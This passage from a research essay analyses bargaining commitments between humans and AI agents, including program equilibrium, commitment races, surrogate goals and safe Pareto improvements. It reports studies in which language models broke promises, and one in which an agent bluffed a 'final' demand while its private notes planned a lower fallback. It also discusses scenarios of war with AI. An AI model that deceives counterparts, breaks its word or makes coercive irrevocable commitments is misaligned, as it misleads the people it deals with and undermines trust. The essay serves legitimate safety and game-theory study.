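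Nobody outside the company had to agree to the change. Under the current text, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026. In one of them, the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

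The pledge was never a demand in a negotiation, and Anthropic had always intended the policy to change as it learned more. Still, the pledge lasted only 29 months, and Anthropic dropped it when being the only one to keep it looked like too great a disadvantage. By the earlier calculation, a commitment that lasted 29 months on average would raise the impatient side's share from 9 to about 11, or to nearly half if the opportunity had a 10 percent chance of disappearing each year.

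Dropping a pledge can also make later ones less believable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI developer worthless. An AI agent that had read the same news could conclude this too.

Other instruments can last longer than a company policy, but someone can usually undo them.

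| Instrument | How long it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Until the company revises it | Its managers and board |
| Statute | Until the legislature repeals or amends it | A later majority |
| Treaty | Often indefinitely, though many treaties allow withdrawal | For its own part, any member that gives notice |
| Contract with a penalty | For the term of the contract | Whoever would collect the penalty |
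| Automatic system | As long as it keeps running | Whoever can switch it off or change its code |

A statute is harder to change than a company policy, but a patient agent can wait for the next election. Even a treaty as serious as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

In ordinary cases, a contract with a penalty is probably the best choice. A supplier could promise to pay large penalties to many third parties if she sells below a stated price. Schelling advised his house buyer to use a similar tactic.

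An automatic system could hold people to a commitment the longest, because it carries out its instructions without anyone's approval. But the people who build one usually want a way to stop it if something goes wrong, and a rival who knows they can stop it can wait for them to do so.

Most of these instruments work by giving control to someone with no stake in the deal. A judge can hold a house buyer to his bet because she gains nothing from the sale. If humanity as a whole were bargaining, the judges, legislators and engineers would all share in the surplus, so they would all gain by dropping a demand that was about to end in impasse. A powerful AI agent would have good reason to expect them to drop it. Only a system that no human could stop would remove the agent's doubt about the commitment, and that system would be dangerous if the demand turned out to be a mistake.

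### Commitments in readable code

An AI agent usually learns of a contract through text, which anyone can write. To check a human's claim that she has made a commitment, the agent needs access to something she doesn't control, such as a public register or a bank. Its owner may prefer not to give it that access, because people have no reason to make a commitment if they know the agent can't verify it, just as they have no reason to send one to Schelling's party who cannot receive letters.

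Computer programs can avoid this problem if they can read each other. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. Tennenholtz (2004) formalized it in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's text before deciding what to do. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching programs while the other's stays the same.

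Such programs could solve the problem in the earlier contest, where attempts to commit succeed half the time and the two sides average 27.3 and 47.8 although both would prefer 40 and 60. Suppose that each side hands in the same program, with two instructions:

1. If the other program is identical to this one, settle on 40 for the impatient side and 60 for the patient side.
2. Otherwise, try to commit to the whole surplus.

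The programs match, so the two sides settle, with 40 going to the impatient side and 60 to the patient side. If the impatient side submits a different program, its rival's program detects the difference and tries to commit. The impatient side then gets 27.3 if it also tries to commit and 4.5 if it doesn't. If the patient side changes its program instead, it gets 47.8 or 45.5. Neither side gains by switching, so the promise to settle is credible.

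Tennenholtz used a program of this kind to get cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. He also proved that programs can support any outcome of a game that gives each player at least what she could get if the others tried to minimize her payoff. In this contest, readable code therefore makes an agreement credible, but the impatient side's share could be anything from 27.3 to 52.2.

It doesn't guarantee an agreement either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that any equilibrium in definite actions remains an equilibrium when players submit programs, because each player can submit one that ignores its input and always takes the same action. Two programs that always try to commit are therefore also in equilibrium, and the sides again get 27.3 and 47.8.

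A program that accepts nothing below 60 would be an irrevocable demand that any rival could check by reading its code. The rival must also be sure that this program is the one that will run. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists two weaknesses of commitments in code: a rival may not be able to inspect all of the code, and its owner may change it after the inspection.

Comparing texts is also too strict to be practical, since one extra space would make two programs different. Language models may be able to judge what a program does instead, an approach that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) develops. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model was right about 88 percent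 of the time, which fell to 84 percent when they replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones. Newer models may do better, but a 12 percent error rate is high for anyone relying on the answer in a single large negotiation.

The larger difficulty is that few important bargainers are short programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that people can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify code, but that the numerical weights that drive a language model are opaque. Humans have no code to show. Two AI agents could commit to each other by exchanging simple programs, but a person could do the same only by letting a program bargain for her.

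### Whether AI agents keep their own commitments

An AI agent's instructions can stay the same for years, and its owner can publish them. The agent doesn't get tired or embarrassed or face elections. In these respects, it should be better than a human at making commitments.

But the owner can also rewrite the instructions overnight, retrain the model or replace it. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) observe that people can start and end AI agents at will, so the agents may lack the stable reputation that makes promises believable. Their remedy was to let the agents negotiate contracts that outside software would enforce. They tested this with language models playing a board game in which each needed the other's coloured chips. The contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading.

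Without enforcement, language models often break their word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), leading models readily broke public promises when it served their interests. In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie* (2026), a Llama model broke 98 percent of its commitments when splitting a restaurant bill but only 10 percent when sharing a resource. A GPT model broke 97 percent of its commitments in the first round of a public-goods game and 5 percent in the last. A rival who had watched either model in one setting could not safely predict what it would do in another.

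Some announcements are bluffs. In a negotiation over $100 in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), one agent called $43 its final demand while its private notes contained an instruction to fall back to $41. Other announcements fail because the agent can't keep them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines replies that rely on abilities an agent doesn't have in the setting where its owner deployed it.

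A human should therefore give little weight to an AI agent's statement that it cannot go lower, and more to evidence that its owner has made it unable to. In the ordinary case, she can also appeal to the owner, who may prefer a worse deal to none. In the hypothetical case, if humans could still retrain the agent, its commitment to a demand would last only until they did, but they would then have little need to bargain with it.

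### How language models respond to binding terms

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test a language model that makes or faces an irrevocable demand before bargaining begins. The closest study, *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), examines contracts.

In one game, a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing, and the seller does best to accept. A seller who foresees this doesn't adapt the product. A contract can help by giving the buyer an option to buy at $15,000. If the only alternative is no sale, the buyer will pay that price for an adapted product. In a weaker version, the buyer can ignore the option and make a lower offer.

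Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played 288 games under each contract, with instructions to maximize profit. The table compares them with people who played a similar game in an experiment that Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz published in 2011.

| Contract | Human pairs in which the seller adapted | AI pairs in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Option that the buyer can ignore and make a lower offer | 67.2% | 0% |
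| Option with no other way to buy | 90.9% | 100% |

A contract term that the buyer could evade still encouraged human sellers to invest. It had no effect on the AI agents, which relied on a contract only when the buyer could not evade it. This did not change when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximize profit. If agents treat human commitments in the same way, a person will gain nothing from a pledge that she can revise.

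The models also accepted very unequal terms. When there was no contract, or only the weaker option, every game ended in a sale, even though buyers offered $1,000 or less in nearly all of them for a product worth at least $10,000 to them. In a separate test, a fixed program proposed prices that left the model a gain of only $500, and both models accepted every time. Students often refuse offers like these. On this evidence, a human with a binding demand could take almost all the surplus from such an agent.

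In these games, however, the models learned from the rules which offers were final, so nobody had to prove a commitment. Each pair played only once, and neither side lost anything by delaying. The results therefore do not show how a patient agent would respond to a human who claims without proof to be committed.

AI models seem to understand commitment tactics. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85 percent of its games, Gemini in 71 percent and GPT-5.2 in 62 percent. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), some prompts include the information that the other party has signed a contract to take a certain action and that a trusted institution has verified it. A bargaining experiment could use the same method to vary how well a human proves that she is committed to her demand.

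### Agents that refuse on principle

A more sophisticated agent might refuse to deal with anyone who commits in order to extract concessions. It would lose the surplus from each deal it refused, but if people knew about the policy, few would try this tactic.

The argument comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives the example of a blackmailer who can start a program that will harm both her and her victim, Fiona, unless Fiona pays $1,000. The blackmailer can predict what Fiona would do, and she starts the program and sends a blackmail letter only if she expects Fiona to pay. Fiona therefore gets the letter and loses $1,000 only if she is someone who would pay.

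*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that an agent should choose a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation it might observe, instead of judging each act once the situation has arisen. An agent that judges act by act will pay when a blackmail letter arrives, because refusing is worse at that point. But if someone were about to steal its source code, the same agent would pay beforehand to bind itself to refuse, since a thief who could read the code could predict its response.

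In the running example, the policy would be to refuse a human who has bound herself to demand 90. If the agent is known to accept such demands, the human makes one and the agent gets 10. If it is known to refuse them, the human may still commit, with some probability p. The agent then expects 91·(1 − p), which is more than 10 if p is below 0.89. Against a demand for 50, refusing leaves the agent better off only if p is below 0.45, so a modest demand is harder to deter.

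The weakest point is that humans have to know the policy. If they can't read the agent's weights and don't believe its announcements, p stays high and the agent only loses deals. The policy is also a commitment, so it has to meet the same conditions as the human's commitment.

Refusing to give way also cannot deter people whose demands don't depend on how the agent will respond. A supplier whose bank forbids her to sell below cost, or a person who insists on half because she thinks it fair, would make the same demand of anyone. People who committed because they expected the agent to give way would claim to have similar reasons, and the agent would need to tell the two groups apart. There is also no agreed baseline for deciding what counts as extortion. A demand for 50 is aggressive compared with 9 but modest compared with an even split.

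Some people find it irrational to refuse blackmail once the threat has been made. Fiona refuses even after receiving the letter, reasoning that if she refuses, she would not have been blackmailed. *Functional Decision Theory* anticipates the objection that she is ignoring what she has just seen, and replies that an agent who reasons this way rarely receives such letters. That is a good reason to adopt the policy in advance, but only if the blackmailer can predict well whether she will refuse.

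A refusing agent can also meet a rival who penalizes refusal. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that for any agent whose workings others can inspect, there are situations where no way of reasoning lets it carry out the best policy. In the extreme example, a powerful being destroys every agent that uses a particular decision theory. In a market, customers could avoid agents known to refuse, and a company losing sales would soon change its agent's instructions.

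Humans can adopt the same policy and not let an agent's refusals deter them, so each side has a reason to settle its policy first. The models in Yao and colleagues' games showed no sign of such a policy, since they accepted offers of almost nothing when the alternative was nothing.

### Software negotiators for the human side

An impatient human could use software to bargain for her, under the same conditions as any other delegate.

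The safest design doesn't let the language model set prices. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), fixed rules calculate every price and the model, if there is one, only writes the messages. A rival cannot argue such a system below its minimum, because the part that reads arguments doesn't set the price. An ordinary language model is less reliable. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), several smaller models playing sellers often disobeyed their instructions and revealed the lowest price they would take. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's study accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2 percent of cases, although the strongest never did.

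The human could also make her delegate patient by writing a high discount factor into its instructions, provided that the rival believed it, but she would still bear the actual losses from any delay. Liang and Xu's agents took about three rounds to agree instead of the 1.25 that theory predicted, and at the discount factors in the experiment this delay wasted 21 to 34 percent of the potential surplus.

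Many current systems don't let a user make a commitment that is both binding and visible to the rival. In the negotiation over $100, the agent on the other side had authority to pay at most $42. When its rival asked for $43, it asked its user whether to accept. Checking was sensible, but a rival who knows that the agent can consult its user has no reason to respect the limit. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) tested a delegate whose decisions users could not veto, which is closer to a binding commitment. However, the researchers hid from the other players whether anyone was using the delegate, so it could not put pressure on them.

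A human may also lose something by sending software. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a bargaining agent that calculates Rubinstein's shares but never offers a human less than 37 percent of the total, because people reject lopsided splits even when that leaves them worse off. Their reputation for refusing bad offers works as a commitment against this agent, though they didn't acquire it deliberately. The agent's minimum offer is 26 percent to another AI agent and 32 percent if it doesn't know which it faces. After a refusal, it offers more than it did before. In the running example, the human would get at least 37 from this agent in person, compared with 8.3 in theory. If she sent a delegate without a visible minimum, she might get only 26.

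A software delegate raises harder problems when the rival is a powerful AI agent with its own goals. The rival might find a flaw in the delegate's code or break into the machine that runs it. A delegate clever enough to resist might have its own goals too, and its users could not check these by reading its weights. A short program that refuses anything less than half the surplus is easier to verify, but it needs an estimate of the surplus, and the rival may be the most capable source of that estimate.

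## Whether humans should bargain this way with AI agents

Even if a patient AI agent would believe a commitment, people may be wiser not to make it. A supplier who loses one contract can look for another customer, but humanity might not get a second chance if its talks with powerful AI agents failed. The people who made the commitment also might not be the ones harmed by the failure.

### The case for committing

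A human who makes no commitment does badly too. In the running example, she gets about 9 of the 100, or nothing if the agent commits to demanding everything.

AI agents may find it easier to bind themselves than people do. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that an AI system could make a devastating commitment by altering its own code, whereas people can't summon a lifelong resolve at will. He also expects others to find an AI system's commitments easier to believe than a person's. If people gave up the tactic on principle, AI agents might be the only ones using it.

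A known limit can also discourage extreme demands. If the agent learns in time that humans have bound themselves to refuse anything below 40, it does best to ask for 60. A limit this modest also gives it a strong reason to agree, because it would lose 60 by refusing.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) states that the ability to commit generally makes an agent strictly more powerful if used carefully. It lists dangers including agents that use commitments to shift burdens onto others, and agents that bind themselves to cooperate and are then exploited.

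### When an impasse is a catastrophe

In the earlier contest, where both sides try to commit to the whole surplus, the impatient side gained whenever attempts succeeded less than about 90 percent of the time. That result assumed that an impasse costs each side only the deal. Suppose it costs 1,000 instead, because failed talks lead to a war. If q is the probability that an attempt succeeds, the human side now gets on average

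100·q·(1 − q) + 9·(1 − q)² − 1,000·q².

This is more than its usual 9 only if q is below 82/1,091, or about 7.5 percent. This calculation does not come from published work. The table extends it to other costs.

| Cost of an impasse | The contest helps the human side if attempts succeed less than | Most the human side can gain over its usual 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% of the time | 18.5 |
| 100 | 43% | 8.8 |
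| 1,000 | 7.5% | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.2 |

At a cost of 1,000, the human side does best when attempts succeed 3.8 percent of the time. Even then, it gains only 1.5 on average, and about one negotiation in 700 ends in catastrophe.

Someone who favours commitment could reply that the agent would see the danger and not try to commit. This is often true if the agent would also lose 1,000 in an impasse. Commitment can add only 9 to the agent's usual 91, so when it expects humans to try to commit, it tries too only if q is below 0.9 percent. The human side can add 91 to its usual 9, and is willing to try even against an agent that is also trying, as long as q is below 8.3 percent. Between these two figures, only the human side tries to commit, and the talks never fail. If q is 5 percent, the human side gets 13.6 on average.

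Above 8.3 percent, each side wants to try to commit only if it expects the other not to, so the outcome depends on which side convinces the other that it will commit. The reply also fails if an impasse would hurt humans much more than the agent. An agent that loses nothing from an impasse tries to commit regardless of what humans do, and above 8.3 percent humans do best by giving way.

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives reasons to think that talks between humans and AI systems with broadly human capabilities could fail in this way. He starts from the standard bargaining model of war, in which fighting is puzzling because it destroys things both sides want. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of a state with an 80 percent chance of beating its rival. If the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting, the stronger state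 can expect 70 from war and the weaker one 10, so both would prefer any settlement that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90.

James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states may still fight because each hides how strong or determined it is, or because neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. Goldstein argues that both problems would be worse between humans and AI. People struggle to measure what AI systems can do or interpret how they work, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. AI capabilities may also rise suddenly. If the agent's chance of winning is 80 percent today and 95 percent next year, humans who accept a 20 percent share now have little reason to expect to keep it.

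A binding human demand doesn't solve this last problem, because humans would need the agent to bind itself not to use its later strength. That is a commitment to honour a deal rather than a tactic for getting a larger share. Goldstein proposes other ways to make war less likely, such as measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth and designing AI systems to be more like humans. Similarity would help partly because enemies usually limit a war by sparing things that both have, and Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return.

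### Mistakes, early decisions and whom they bind

An automatic commitment can also take effect by mistake. Suppose a system that nobody can stop enforces a human demand for 50, and the agent accepts. There is still a probability e that the system misreads the acceptance as a refusal and causes the loss of 1,000. The system is better than no commitment only if

50·(1 − e) − 1,000·e > 9,

which means that e must be below 3.9 percent. If the system had to stay in place for years and had a 1 percent chance of error each year, it would pass this limit in about four years. A contract with a penalty avoids this problem in ordinary business, because people can still pay the penalty and make the deal.

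A bargainer who commits early also can't use what she learns later. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the agent has an alternative worth 60, and humans would find out during the talks whether it does. If they wait, they can demand 50 when the agent has no alternative and 40 when it does, for an average of 49. If they have already committed to demanding 50, the talks fail when the agent has the alternative. Their average result is then a gain of 45 if failure leaves them with nothing, or a loss of 55 if failure means losing 1,000.

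Waiting is also risky, because the agent may commit in the meantime. A human might reasonably give up 4 to avoid that if she would lose nothing in an impasse, but she shouldn't if she would lose 1,000. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes a compromise in which agents make partial commitments early but put off the rest until they have learned or thought more. Humans could likewise rule out accepting less than 20 and decide later how much more to ask for.

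Only a few people, such as the heads of an AI company or a government, might be able to bind humanity, and they might keep most of the gain while everyone shared the loss. If they received the whole gain but bore only 1 percent of the cost of 1,000, the contest would look worthwhile to them whenever attempts succeeded less than 81 percent of the time. For humanity as a whole, the limit would still be 7.5 percent.

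Governments already bind people who never agreed to a treaty, so their lack of consent doesn't rule out every commitment, but it is a reason to let a legislature approve the demand first. Ratification can also strengthen a negotiator's position, as in the two-thirds rules discussed earlier. But a vote takes time, and the people who would live with the result longest might be too young to take part.

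Finally, AI agents might have interests that deserve fair terms. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes compensation for AI systems' labour among the things they might bargain over. If such a system can be better or worse off, a human who gets 90 by binding herself has no better claim to it than the system would have to the 91 it could get by waiting. This is a reason to choose a modest demand. A commitment to refuse anything below half would stop the agent from exploiting its patience and still leave it half.

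The objection is weaker in ordinary business, where the agent bargains for a company that can look after its own interests. For agents with their own goals, Goldstein suggests letting them participate in democratic institutions. He proposes this to prevent war, but it would also let the agents pursue their interests without the two sides making binding demands against each other.

### Commitment races

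Kokotajlo's argument about commitment races concerns agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences, regardless of how the choice arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to any credible threat, unless it cares enough about its reputation. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

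Who moves first depends on what each agent knows, not on clock time. An agent that learns of its rival's commitment before making its own has in effect moved second. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before learning much about the other, and often before thinking carefully about what to demand.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that both resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its limit, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When they meet years later, their commitments lead to all-out war.

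For example, suppose two sides are dividing 100, but side 2 has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side two-thirds of the most it could use, so side 1 gets 66.7 and side 2 gets 33.3. If each side believes the solution that favours it is fair and insists on it, their demands add up to 116.7.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit from thinking longer, but each gains an advantage by committing sooner. Another objection is that people seldom carry out threats that would also harm themselves. He answers that AI systems might be harder to retaliate against, and might care less about their reputations if they expected few later encounters with powerful rivals. Such fights also happen among humans, especially where no one has authority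 over them.

A third objection is that an agent foolish enough to enter a commitment race would also fall for other bad arguments for acting quickly, so it could not hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it. He thinks the stakes justify more work on preventing disastrous commitments, though he is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem.

Later writers have disagreed about how easily a very intelligent system could avoid the problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can escape its rival's influence by committing before it simulates the rival. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposed solution would keep a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

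*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026, Center on Long-Term Risk) gives an example of two AI systems making incompatible demands without either having to be foolish. Each can bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource, but verifying what the other has done takes time, and both commit during that delay.

In the online discussion of the agenda, one commenter expected smart agents to solve the problem by adopting a policy that leaves nobody anything to gain from threatening them. DiGiovanni replied that the rival may have committed earlier, when it expected a different policy. The commitment may then be a mistake, but the rival still has to carry it out. This is a good answer to the claim that the problem disappears, though it doesn't show how often agents would make such mistakes.

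Humans would probably lose a race to commit if it depended on speed. They might do better if it depended on what each side knows, because a law passed before an AI agent exists could be among the first things the agent learns. But people know least about the agent before it exists, so they could win the race and still have made a bad demand.

### Commitments with conditions

A conditional commitment binds one side to an action that depends on what the other side has committed to. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) traces the idea to Kalai and colleagues in 2010. The earlier programs that settled only with identical copies of themselves were commitments of this kind.

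Adding a condition to a commitment could prevent a clash. Humans might commit to demanding 60 unless the agent has already committed to more than 40, in which case they would accept what is left. But DiGiovanni points out that a rival who knows about the condition can exploit it by making a high demand. The agent would commit to 91, leaving the humans with 9 again. Both sides may therefore prefer unconditional commitments, which would bring back the risk of a clash.

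*A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes an agent with a conditional commitment. It demands everything if it can prove that its rival would eventually accept, and otherwise accepts no less than half, so a rival gains nothing by demanding more than half. Two such agents can settle on an even split, but either would still clash with a rival that has unconditionally committed to demanding 70%.

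The other difficulty is verification. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, DiGiovanni and Clifton's 2023 version requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical, and people can't do it at all. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Humans could make such a promise, but the check might come too late if a single violation caused a catastrophe.

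### Safe Pareto improvements

Some researchers try to make a clash less harmful without changing the demands. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the sides bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were, and sometimes leaves them better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* for people who send representatives to bargain for them. In their opening example, two countries want to annex a desert where geologists have found oil, and each worries that the other will send its army.

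The countries could instruct their representatives to make the same demands as before, but to settle any clash by lottery. The lottery would give each country the same chance of getting the desert as a war would, without the destruction.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) work through a smaller case in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting at one of three possible times. The assistants can read each other's programs.

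| Outcome | Value to the first person | Value to the second person |
|---|---|---|
| They meet in slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| They meet in slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| They meet in slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The assistants choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

If each person expects the other's assistant to give way, the first assistant insists on slot 1 and the second on slot 2. The two people then don't meet, and both get 0. To prevent this, each person can wrap the original program in a new one that works as follows.

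1. Check whether the other program also has this renegotiation step. If it doesn't, run the original program.
2. If it does, work out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If they would choose the same slot, choose that slot. If they would choose different slots, choose slot 3.

The two people now get 1 each instead of 0. If the original programs would have agreed, nothing changes, and neither assistant softens its demand towards a rival that lacks the extra step.

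The sides still have to agree on a fallback, which could start the original dispute again. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution by showing that, under certain assumptions about what players expect of each other, each player is willing to renegotiate at least to the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this payoff is 1, because a person gets 1 even in the slot that the other prefers. A player who accepts this much gives the rival no more than the rival would get by winning outright.

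When two sides divide 100, the lowest such payoff is zero, because one efficient division gives everything to the other side. A guarantee of zero is still much better than losing 1,000. In the catastrophic contest, the two sides would walk away from a clash without harming each other, and the human side would again gain as long as attempts succeeded less than 90 percent of the time.

This benefit assumes that both sides would behave the same way without the fallback. Suppose attempts to commit succeed half the time and, without the fallback, the cost of 1,000 would deter the agent from trying. The human side would then try alone and average 54.5, leaving the agent with 45.5. With the fallback, the agent risks less and also tries. The human side's average falls to 27.3, while the agent's rises to 47.8.

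DiGiovanni discusses this danger and suggests a condition called participation independence, which requires each side to make the same demands it would have made if the other had refused to take part in the arrangement. An agent that met the condition would stay out of the contest, and the human side would keep its 54.5. But humans would need to verify what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose, which is hard with a large language model.

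The agenda also reports that the more advanced program from the 2024 paper offers its fallback unconditionally, so a rival loses little by renegotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional would fix this weakness, but has not yet confirmed it formally.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that earlier decisions could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval, and a war might then leave nobody to approve a change that would limit further conflict. The centre's *Summer Update 2026* describes a February 2026 workshop on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely. The agenda that followed includes tests of whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.

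### Surrogate goals

The owner of an AI agent can reduce the harm from threats by giving the agent a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal that the owner doesn't care about. The owner hopes that anyone who makes a threat will target that goal. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann published the first account of it a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

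*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can have his AI agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

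Alice has to believe that the agent treats the two threats alike. But if it does, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could encourage her to switch by making the agent slightly less likely to give in to real threats. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann identifies private information as another obstacle, because neither side may know how attractive each threat is to the other.

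Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways to give language models a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly surrogate threat. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning (additional training on examples) or a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the model decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, and then responds to the rewritten version with no record of the first two steps.

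Separating the steps matters because a model might be less likely to give in if it had information that the threat was harmless to its user. The procedure also had the fewest side effects on behaviour in other situations. However, the fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is much older than current models, and none of the results show that a real threatener would trust the agent enough to change targets.

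Surrogate goals could protect people who bargain through software, but they wouldn't offset a rival's patience. Alice would still be as likely to drive Bob out of the market. DiGiovanni also notes an argument that surrogate goals work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that chose its demands first would have no stake in the surrogate goal and might demand too much.

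### Bargaining better without binding oneself

A human can often improve her share without risking incompatible demands, most directly by making delay less harmful to her. If she lowers her discount rate from 0.10 to 0.05, her share rises from 9 to 17 percent. At 0.02 she gets 33 percent, and at 0.01 she gets half. A small supplier could lower its rate with savings or a line of credit. A country could keep older systems running so that it doesn't urgently need an AI agent's services.

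This approach only requires the agent to believe that humans are able to wait, not that they will act against their own interests. If both sides prepare this way, they still reach agreement. But reserves are expensive, and a very patient agent would keep most of its advantage. A human side with a discount rate of 0.02 would get only about 5 percent of the surplus against an agent with a rate of 0.001.

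A patient agent has little reason to agree to a deadline, but a third party might impose one. For example, a law could require companies' AI agents to finish talks with small suppliers within a month and specify who makes the last offer. A deadline is effective because it makes permanent failure possible on a known date, which also makes it dangerous where an impasse would be catastrophic.

A mediator could address the danger in DiGiovanni's example, where two AI systems commit before either can verify what the other has done. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that a third-party server trusted by both sides could tell them about each other's commitments. Such a server could also keep a register of binding demands and accept a new one only if it was compatible with those already there. This would prevent incompatible commitments within the register but reward whoever registered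 first. To avoid that, the mediator might instead collect proposals privately and announce only whether they were compatible. Neither design helps if a side can commit without going through the mediator, or if humans and the agent can't find a mediator that both trust.

People can also bargain together. If an AI agent needs only one of two identical suppliers, each has a reason to undercut the other until neither gets much of anything. If they negotiate as a group, they get at least the 9 that a single impatient side would receive, and they can share the losses from holding out. Competition law may forbid companies from doing this, but governments can agree on a common position by treaty. They would do better to require a large majority than unanimity, which causes delays.
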